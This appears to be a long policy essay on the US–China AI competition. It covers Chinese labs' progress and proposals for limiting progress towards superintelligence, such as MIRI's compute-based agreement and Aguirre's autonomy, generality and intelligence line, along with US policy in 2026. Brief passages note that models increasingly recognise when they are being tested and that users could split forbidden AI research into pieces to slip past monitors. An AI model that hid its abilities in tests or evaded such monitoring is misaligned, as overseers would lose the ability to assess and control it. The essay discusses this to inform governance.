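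Chinese labs' independent work explains much of their progress. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at Davos that her company had built a model comparable to those of frontier labs with 1% of their resources. That figure is the company's own estimate, but the methods are public. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only about 104 billion of them for each piece of text, so it needs roughly 4% of the calculation that using them all would require. Chinese labs also store parameters less precisely. A model of that size takes up 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but 1,400 at 4 bits, so it fits on a quarter as many chips.

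Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, lets a lab benefit from a stronger model's training without doing the research behind it. Brookings says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported that others have distilled their models. It considers distillation only part of the explanation for Chinese labs' progress, because those labs also publish innovations that American AI leaders recognise as genuine.

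Distillation can help a Chinese lab stay within a few months of the leading American models, but it can hardly put the lab ahead. The lab can't query a model before its American owner releases it, and then needs time to train on the answers. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively fixable. If they are right, American companies could lengthen their lead by detecting and blocking distillation, without speeding up their own research.

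Evidence about theft is harder to find. The Wire China reported that Ding Linwei stole documents about a technology company's AI chips, but that a California judge overturned the jury's verdict of economic espionage. Even when documents have clearly left a company, outsiders can rarely tell whether a Chinese lab built anything with them. Spies also have good reason to hide their work, so the shortage of proven cases doesn't show that theft is rare.

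Open publication helps both countries. Chinese labs release their weights and describe their methods, so American engineers can study Chinese advances more easily than Chinese engineers can study the latest work at OpenAI. Brookings reports that a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups prefer to build on Chinese models.

Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a government think tank on information technology, wrote in *Qiushi* that Chinese teams can often match or overtake a key technology within one or two cycles of new models. Yang complains that China is used to "follow-style" innovation, improving on paths that others have opened, and that the main theoretical breakthroughs in deep learning and large models came mostly from the West. Both views can be true, since a country can be very good at catching up while still depending on others to open new paths.

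### Where China already leads

On several other measures, America is the country that has to catch up:

| Field | Who is ahead | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI models | United States | About 4 months over open Chinese models; 6 to 12 months by Amodei's estimate |
| AI compute | United States | About 70% of the world's total against 10% |
| Factory robots in use | China | About 2.03 million against 394,000 in 2024 |
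| Electricity generation | China | More than twice as much in 2023 |
| Batteries | China | Ahead at every stage of the supply chain |
| Use of open models | China | More total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, according to Brookings |

Combining these into one national score requires deciding how many months of lead in AI models are worth a million robots, and that depends on what the lead is for. The better model matters most in a contest to find flaws in software, but in a long war, the capacity to build more drones and batteries might be worth more than a four-month lead in AI.

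China is also adding to its strengths. Brookings describes Chinese firms racing to mass-produce humanoid robots by the thousands, helped by nearby suppliers and cheap manufacturing. The five-year plan includes about 100 gigawatts of new pumped-storage hydropower, which stores electricity by pumping water uphill. China would still lead in these fields for years if it gave up on frontier AI. America has most of the world's AI chips, and it would keep that advantage even if China stole the best American model.

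### What a Chinese race would look like

Chan suggests three signs that Beijing had begun to race: unrestricted imports of AI chips, central control of compute, and a turn away from open models. The plan for very large clusters suggests a fourth.

| Sign of a race | What China was doing in 2026 | Another possible reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing imports every advanced chip it can get | Limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 to help Chinese chipmakers | Companies need more chips to serve customers |
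| The state takes over companies' data centres for one project | Linking data centres, but leaving Alibaba and Tencent in charge of theirs | The government wants less idle capacity |
| Leading labs stop releasing their best models | Releasing Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as open models | Companies want revenue, or officials fear misuse |
| The state builds a very large cluster | Planning feasibility studies | Ordinary demand for AI is growing |

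The import limits are good evidence against a sprint. A government that expected the next two years to decide everything would buy the best chips available and worry about its own chipmakers later. But one planning for a contest in the 2030s might do what Beijing is doing, and accept weaker models now so that America can't cut off its chips later. So the limits are better evidence of China's timetable than of its final aim.

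A Chinese turn away from open models would be the easiest change to misread as a sign of a government crash programme. Arcesati reports that China may restrict access to some of its open models, but she can't yet tell whether officials are worried about safety or about leaking know-how. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says training costs are pushing companies towards closed models anyway. Most leading American models are already closed, without any such programme.

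The clearest sign that China was racing would be central control of compute, because that is how a country with few chips could compete. The United States has 70% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%. If five American companies split their country's share equally, each would have 14%, which is not far above China's total. To use all of China's compute for a single project, the government would have to take chips away from paying customers at Alibaba, Tencent and other firms, and those customers would notice. The chips would also be scattered among many sites, which makes it harder to train one model on all of them, so officials serious about racing would probably start moving them together.

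A halt in publishing can also be a sign of a secret project. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Chinese labs now publish their models' weights and technical reports, and their founders discuss AGI in podcasts. If several of these labs went quiet at once while their staff and chips moved to a new site, foreign governments would have good reason to think a race had begun.

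## Where a technical line could be drawn

A country that wants to lead in AI without building superintelligence has to tell its companies where to stop. Banning superintelligence isn't enough, because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A workable line has to depend on something easier to observe, such as what a system does, how much computation went into it or what its developers are researching.

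### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, draws the line around systems that combine three properties:

- Autonomy: the system carries out long or complex tasks with little human oversight, as a driverless car or a trading bot does.
- Generality: it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers never trained it for, as GPT-4 did.
- Intelligence: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does at predicting the shapes of proteins.

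AlphaFold is narrow, and GPT-4 did little without a person directing it, so neither crosses the line. Aguirre argues that people combine all three properties, and that a machine that also combined them could replace people entirely. His rules get stricter as a system has more of the properties. They rely on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

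| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Perhaps a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above a cap on computation | No training until countries agree to lift the cap | No release |

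Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties pay for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers were careful. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. Developers could still build many of what Aguirre calls tools, including medical and scientific models, driverless cars and general systems that answer questions without acting.

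The line is weakest on autonomy because, as Aguirre concedes, it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A user can ask a question-answering model for the next step in a plan, have a simple program carry it out, and then ask again. Aguirre suggests training models to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do. Either change would make the models less useful to paying customers.

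In March 2025, he could say that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. Companies now sell general models as agents that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best of these seem to belong in the strictest of his categories that still permit release. A government that adopted his line today would have to get products that people already use withdrawn or weakened, which is much harder than stopping companies from building them.

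### Tests that trigger a halt

A government could instead name dangerous abilities, such as designing a biological weapon, and stop work on any model that showed them in tests. Amodei's proposed law includes thresholds of this kind. Models without these abilities would stay legal, however large they were, so a perfect test would cost the economy very little.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, says that testers can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. Someone might also bring it out months after the model passed, by finding a better way to prompt it.

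The test also comes late, because by the time a model fails it, the weights exist and a spy can steal them. Testing during training helps, but abilities can appear between tests.

Tests work better as an alarm. If a country has promised to stop improving its AI and its new models suddenly score much higher, inspectors have good reason to look for secret research. Testing requires access to the models, so it can't expose a project that is entirely hidden.

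### MIRI's agreement

Computation is much easier to measure than ability. The most detailed proposal for a limit based on computation is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues defend the draft in a conference paper of the same name. They say they would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

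The draft counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Its limits are easier to picture in terms of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of comparison. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | A week to two years |
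| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with a few exceptions | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | More than ten weeks |

The ban's limit is lower than the computation used to train the leading models of mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, took about three times the permitted amount. People could keep using it and the 50 to 100 other models that were already over the limit at that time, but nobody could train another model with that much computation. MIRI chose a low limit because no one knows how much computation it takes to make a dangerous model, and because better methods would make later models trained with the same amount more capable.

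Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. The United States and China would run the agreement together, each with a veto.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. The restrictions cover research into better ways to train general models, spreading a training run over many small sites, and better AI chips. The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery, medical diagnosis, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks. The technical staff can also authorise large training runs for purposes such as medicine and driverless cars, unless the United States or China objects. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, which MIRI has since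 revised, required a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council for these exceptions.

### How a limit on computation wears away

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A limit that stays the same therefore allows stronger models every year. If research continues at some multiple of its recent pace, the time before the requirement falls by a given factor is

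years = log(factor) ÷ (pace × log 3)

For MIRI's agreement, the crucial drop in the compute needed to reach a given capability is a factor of 100, because the ban starts at 100 times the level below which nobody needs permission. After a drop that large, someone with 16 H100s could train, in a week, a model as capable as one the agreement originally banned.

| Pace of research | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time to fall a hundredfold |
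|---|---|---|
| Three times the recent pace, with AI doing much of the work | 27-fold | 1.4 years |
| Recent pace | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| A tenth of the recent pace | 1.1-fold | 42 years |

The bottom row shows why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, the limit could last for decades. That may be too hopeful, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and because progress comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own, which is nearly two years' progress at the recent pace.

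A government could also keep lowering the limit. To offset a threefold yearly improvement, it would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ to about 10²² within roughly four years, and ordinary medical or driving models might then need permission. MIRI's proposal would let the agreement's director lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

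Aguirre sets his cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and doesn't propose a general ban on research into better methods. If methods keep improving at the recent pace, within six years a company could stay under his cap and train a model that would take about 700 times as much computation today. He acknowledges that caps will become harder to maintain and may need to fall, but he still wants them as a hard backstop that would effectively prohibit superintelligence.

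His accounting adds a larger model's computation to that of any model trained on its answers, so a company can't get under the cap by distilling a large model into a small one. He also limits a finished system's running speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. The limit matters because developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. MIRI's draft has no such limit, and Scher and colleagues list this way of improving AI among the developments that could weaken their agreement.

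### When AI does the research

A limit on AI research has to cover research done by AI models. Amodei wants companies to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. A stricter rule would forbid this use altogether but let companies keep selling the model for other work.

To enforce such a line, Scher suggests automated systems that read users' requests to models and the models' output, and flag forbidden research. Other software could review the code that AI companies write. Forbidden research would be hard to detect because AI research consists largely of ordinary programming. Code that cleans a data set or schedules jobs on a thousand chips might serve a hospital, a bank or a secret AI project, and a user can divide forbidden work into harmless-looking pieces.

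A government could try to prevent companies from building models with these skills. Scher's example is a rule that would cap code at 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. This would be easier to enforce than a rule about how models are used, but it would probably ruin coding assistants, which are among AI's most successful products.

MIRI's draft mostly avoids the problem because Scher and colleagues judged, as of August 2025, that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing AI research very much. That judgement is out of date, since AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research. Scher and colleagues warned that once there were models that could advance research this way, governments would have to control how people ran them as well as how companies trained new ones, and that the controls would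 be more invasive. An agreement signed now would need those controls from the start.

### Finding the chips

At a declared data centre, inspectors can measure electricity use and network traffic, install cameras, and rerun a sample of the work to check whether the owner described it honestly. They can also restrict the connections between chips. Training a large model with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so slow connections would allow a company to serve customers but not to train large models. Chips that can reliably report their own use would need less inspection, but MIRI expects secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

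Secret data centres are the hardest problem. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. MIRI's agreement leaves clusters of that size unmonitored.

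Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team with a small cluster would eventually need a large one to find out which of its ideas work at scale. Inspectors could catch the team there by checking the training code for unfamiliar methods. MIRI would allow only techniques from an approved list in any run large enough to need permission. This check fails if the team has its own large secret site.

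Scher relies most on spies and whistleblowers to detect hidden projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. The American programme for reporting financial fraud gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families. But a project that used AI systems to do research would employ fewer people who might talk.

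A serious weakness of MIRI's draft is that the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours only if the executive council agreed unanimously, and those two countries would be its only initial members. Under MIRI's earlier draft, a majority of the council could order an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't let a country refuse an inspection demanded by another member, although no member has ever demanded one.

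### The test that superintelligence was supposed to pass

Katzke and Futerman were more optimistic about verification in 2024. They relied on the theory of arms control in Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which is based on two features of a technology with both military and civilian uses: how easily outsiders can distinguish those uses, and how far the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. Outsiders can easily tell a battleship from a cargo ship, for example, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

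Inspectors need to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is widely integrated into the military and the economy, a close look also reveals military and commercial secrets. Arms control works best when the uses are easy to distinguish and the technology is not widely integrated, because inspectors can then confirm that a country is keeping its promise without learning much else.

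Katzke and Futerman conceded that AI in general fails on both counts, but thought that superintelligence would pass. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and no economy could depend on a system that didn't yet exist. They added that this could change if developers learned to train such a system on scattered chips or with much less computation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic about AI as a whole. It rates AI's civilian and military uses as "inseparable" and gives nuclear technology "limited separability", though these ratings are only the author's own judgement.

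In late 2026, a project's size is still a good sign that it is at the frontier, but a poor guide to its purpose. The companies nearest to superintelligence build the largest data centres to train and run products for paying customers. An inspector who found an enormous training run would know that someone was building a very capable model, but not whether it was meant to be the next chatbot, a step towards superintelligence or, quite possibly, both.

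The claim about integration is true of superintelligence itself, but governments have to stop the work that leads to it. The best current models already write software, answer customers' questions and help with research throughout the economy. So the project Katzke and Futerman thought would pass the test now looks much more like the general-purpose AI they thought would fail it.

MIRI's agreement avoids the first difficulty by disregarding the purpose of a training run. It would ban every run above a certain size, so inspectors would only have to measure size, but the ban would also cover civilian products. Integration remains a problem, because the chips that inspectors need to watch also handle the work of banks, hospitals and armies. MIRI would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but a government that wanted to cheat would then have a reason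 to call a site sensitive.

Katzke and Futerman can reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect in a trust dilemma. That helps with an occasional missed violation, but much less if a few hundred hidden chips running automated AI researchers could make the limits useless.

### What a country could still lead in

Much of AI's value comes from systems well below these lines. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that it had begun a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. A stronger general model might find more such drugs, but testing them in patients would still take time.

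Driverless cars are another success for specialised AI. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Aguirre points out that driving looks like a narrow task, but doing it reliably enough requires broad knowledge of the world. This may be why MIRI exempts driverless cars from its ban on large training runs.

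General models can do things that nobody would have built a specialised system to do. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026), an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them with very little human guidance. A country that stayed below MIRI's line would give up the next model of this kind, and perhaps any discoveries in physics or engineering that it led to.

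Robotics offers examples of both approaches. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, a general language model, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid running its robotics models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The tasks were too different to compare the results directly. But a factory mostly needs a robot that does a few jobs almost perfectly, and a specialised system still looks like the safer choice for that.

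Systems between the two extremes could recover some of the loss. Aguirre suggests using half of a permitted computation budget to train a general model and the other half to make it excellent in one field. The result might be superhuman in, say, materials science and close to human elsewhere. A company could build many such systems, but someone who combined enough of them might regain much of the generality the line was meant to prevent.

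Existing general models also have much unused potential. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that GPT-4 and its contemporaries could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" without larger successors. Today's models are far stronger, and most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had not yet seen any effect of AI on productivity. If adoption is the main constraint, the loss from a freeze would be much smaller in its first few years than the difference between old and new models suggests.

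Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This seems too strong for existing models. If both countries stopped training, the best American models would still be better than the best Chinese ones, and American companies would have far more chips to run them on. But America would lose the chance to use those chips to pull further ahead. It would lose more if inspectors allowed only models that couldn't do AI research, because that rule would exclude the strongest models first.

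MIRI's research limits would also restrict work on better AI chips, which would hold back one of America's strongest industries. They could also hurt production of ordinary chips, since factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and smartphone chips. Under Aguirre's looser line, chip designers could continue their work and American companies could use much more of their compute, but AI could also get closer to superintelligence.

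Either line would make the rest of the competition more important. A country that stopped competing to build the largest models could still compete to make better drugs, cars and robots and to get more firms using them. America has strong companies in all these fields, but it would give up some of its advantage in frontier AI while China kept its lead in batteries, electricity and factory robots.

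## Which goal American policy serves

Most American technology policies could serve several purposes. Whether a policy would still be worth doing if nobody ever built superintelligence is a better guide to its purpose than what officials call it. A new power station would still be worth building, because homes and factories could use the electricity. Paying double to finish a data centre six months early probably wouldn't be worthwhile, unless those six months could decide something important.

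A policy that passes the test can still help someone who is racing, since power stations also supply training clusters. A policy that fails may not serve a race. For example, Amodei has proposed that companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. The wait would be mostly pointless if AI could never improve itself quickly, but it is meant to slow companies down. So the table also gives each policy's effect on a race.

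| Policy | Worth doing if nobody ever builds superintelligence? | Effect on a race to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly yes | Speeds up the leading labs along with everyone else |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Yes, but supporters of a general lead disagree about how strict to be | Slows the main rival |
| H200 chip sales to China, December 2025 | Perhaps, for revenue and market share | Helps the main rival |
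| Chip factories, energy and research | Yes | Helps |
| Skilled immigration | Yes | Helps |
| Exports of American AI systems | Yes | Little help, and uses chips that could train models at home |
| Security against theft | Yes, though perhaps not at the most expensive level | Protects the leader |
| Military adoption | Yes | Little |
| Faster approval of giant data centres | Yes, up to the level of ordinary demand | Helps a great deal |
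| Early government access to models, June 2026 | Yes | Little |
| Crash programme for AGI (proposed in 2024) | No, at least not at crash speed | Is itself a race, or close to one |

Nearly every policy the government has adopted meets this test, and the subsidies for chip factories clearly do. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and its supporters worried mostly about relying on Taiwan for the chips in cars, phones and weapons.

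Skilled immigration also serves both goals, because both need engineers, but the government has often restricted it. In September 2025, Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

Security is worth paying for in any industry with valuable secrets. Keeping out the best state hackers takes far more money, and the case for spending it gets stronger as AI models get more dangerous. That case doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence, since a stolen model that can break into company networks is already a serious problem.

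### The action plan and the export programme

The Action Plan's introduction, signed by the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios and two other senior officials, says, "The AI race is America's to win." Rendall and colleagues count the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" as part of a dangerous story about a race. The plan's contents are much more ordinary. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists deregulation, retraining for workers, chip manufacturing, cybersecurity, biosecurity, research into how AI models work, and support for open-source AI. Support for open-source AI fits a race particularly badly, because China can download an open American model as easily as anyone else.

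Deregulation is harder to classify because the same promise to remove barriers covers both AI adoption and frontier training. A hospital that can get a diagnostic system approved faster will adopt AI sooner, which serves a general lead. A lab that faces no rules on training frontier models can move faster towards superintelligence.

Kratsios mostly makes the first argument. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he called adoption "the critical bottleneck" and said that a lack of public trust and uncertainty about regulation were holding it back in America. He wants rules for particular industries and uses. His position is close to Jeffrey Ding's view that countries gain most by spreading a technology widely.

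He also described the American AI Exports Program, which helps other countries buy American chips, models and data centres. Several agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, have started programmes to finance the purchases, and a new branch of the Peace Corps will send technical volunteers to help governments use what they buy. If AI is like electricity, this makes sense, because foreign customers pay for American research and build their own products on American systems. Someone who expected superintelligence to decide everything within a few years would be more inclined to keep the chips in the United States.

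### Why chip controls serve both goals

A Chinese company with fewer advanced chips can train fewer large models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Training and experiments matter in a race to superintelligence. Serving customers matters for a general lead, because Chinese factories, hospitals and armed forces also need chips to use AI widely. Two officials could therefore support the same chip export rule while disagreeing about superintelligence.

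People who want only a general lead also disagree about these controls. Those who care most about market share want to sell China chips that are good but not the best. They argue that the sales pay for American research, take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese programmers working with American tools. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Those who want to deny China compute reply that every chip sold makes a Chinese competitor stronger now, while Chinese developers may never become dependent on American technology.

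A rough calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose America has 70 units of compute and China has 10, following Kahl's estimates, and Nvidia sells China another five.

| What happens | American compute | Chinese compute | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 70 | 10 | 7.0 times |
| Nvidia makes five extra units for China | 70 | 15 | 4.7 times |
| Nvidia diverts five units from American customers | 65 | 15 | 4.3 times |
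| Nvidia makes five extra units, and Chinese chipmakers sell three fewer | 70 | 12 | 5.8 times |

The sale leaves America's immediate advantage unchanged only if Chinese chipmakers lose one unit of sales for every unit Nvidia gains. That seems unlikely while Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. The market-share argument is stronger over a decade, because Huawei might build fewer factories if it had less revenue. The argument therefore suits someone who expects a long competition much better than someone who expects a race to end soon.

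In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. A government that believed the next few years would decide who dominated the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to win, even for a share of the revenue. But the government still limited China's access to compute by keeping Nvidia's best chips off limits.

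It also seems to have mattered less than either side expected. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was building its own chip industry, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). If China won't buy the chips, neither America's market share nor China's compute will grow much.

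Chinese companies had other ways to get compute, including renting it from data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted chip exports to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the department also required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion to China. The same rule formally rescinded President Biden's worldwide licensing system, which Commerce had stopped enforcing in early 2025 but had not replaced. Reuters reports that in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

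The rule aims to undermine Chinese companies' ability to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Because "SI" has covered any AI since the September order renamed it, this wording doesn't establish that the goal is to win a race to superintelligence. The exemptions are better evidence of the goal. Commerce left out systems used by online retailers and social media companies because it didn't consider them the same threat to national security, which suggests that it is more worried about frontier models than about China's economy as a whole. That would fit a race, but it would also fit an ordinary fear of hacking and better weapons. The exemption may be hard to enforce, since Alibaba is both an online retailer and the developer of Qwen, and officials would have to find out which business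 was using a rented chip.

The rule also conflicts with the export programme. In New Delhi, Kratsios criticised Biden's system for putting partner countries "in a supposed second tier". Nine months later, the administration put five countries that might buy American AI into a separate higher-risk group.

The administration was divided on the issue. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN, says that Bessent had challenged Lutnick over it earlier that month. Reuters reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Lutnick's department issued it. The timing was also partly due to a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that American officials were investigating as they searched for diverted chips. So the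 stricter rule may not mean that anyone had decided superintelligence was near.

### When a data centre becomes a bet on superintelligence

Faster approval of data centres passes the test if ordinary customers would cover the data centres' cost. Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion and its chips last five years. If customers pay $12 billion a year more than it costs to run, it earns $60 billion over five years and is worth building whether or not superintelligence arrives. If they pay only $8 billion more, it earns $40 billion and its owner loses $10 billion.

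The owner might build it anyway, since a 10% chance of winning a $100 billion prize would make up the difference. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decisive would put the prize far higher. The more companies spend beyond what ordinary customers will pay for, the more their plans depend on such a prize. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this spending ordinary demand would justify, and some executives may not know either.

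The government mostly doesn't pay for these sites, so it can approve them without taking a view on superintelligence. Trump's order on data centre permits, signed the day the Action Plan came out, covers large sites for running AI models as well as training them. His public arguments are also about local prosperity. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that he said communities should oppose data centres only if they want to end up "backwards and poor".

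But once a company has the site, it can switch chips from serving customers to training a larger model. An official who wanted only a general lead could attach conditions, such as reserving a minimum share of compute for customers. Without such conditions, a policy that passes the test also builds most of what a race would need.

### Early access to models

In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to let the government review their most capable models before release. The review is voluntary, and companies submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Current models can already break into hardened company networks in tests, so officials have good reason to examine them even if AI never gets much stronger.

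A 30-day review also does little to slow a race, because the company can still use the model internally, including to build the next one, while officials study it. Amodei's waiting period would restrict that internal use.

The government went much further in the month it issued the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* says officials acted against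 Anthropic's models because of a hacking incident linked to China.

The administration took the best models of Anthropic, a leading American lab, off the market for almost three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a race to superintelligence regardless of the consequences. But Anthropic could presumably continue its research, and the reported reason for the removal was hacking. Officials were protecting national security in the present and may not have been thinking about superintelligence.

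### From September to December 2026

In May 2026, after a summit in Beijing, Trump said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. In *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, Salvador (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He wanted agreements to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, with technical verification so that America wouldn't have to trust China. At that point, Trump's supporters could defend working with China on AI safety as Trump's own position.

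By September, Trump was much less interested. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, reporters asked Trump about it. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he allowed for some guardrails without naming any, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces". He said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". This implies that the race has an end, but he hasn't said what would count as winning or what the winner would gain.

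Congress wasn't ready to overrule him. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed its leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement on what to pass. At a hearing in June, members of both parties had supported keeping America's lead over China, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. House Speaker Mike Johnson used that aim to argue against regulation, saying that with a moratorium or heavy rules "we'll lose the race to China". But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

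Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit. The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it might prevent a disaster, for example if a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers by mistake and Beijing had to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack.

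Trump spent the next few days playing down cooperation. On 26 September he told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes", and said of China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On the morning of 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. Gold noted in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) that even Xi had been more willing to talk about risks.

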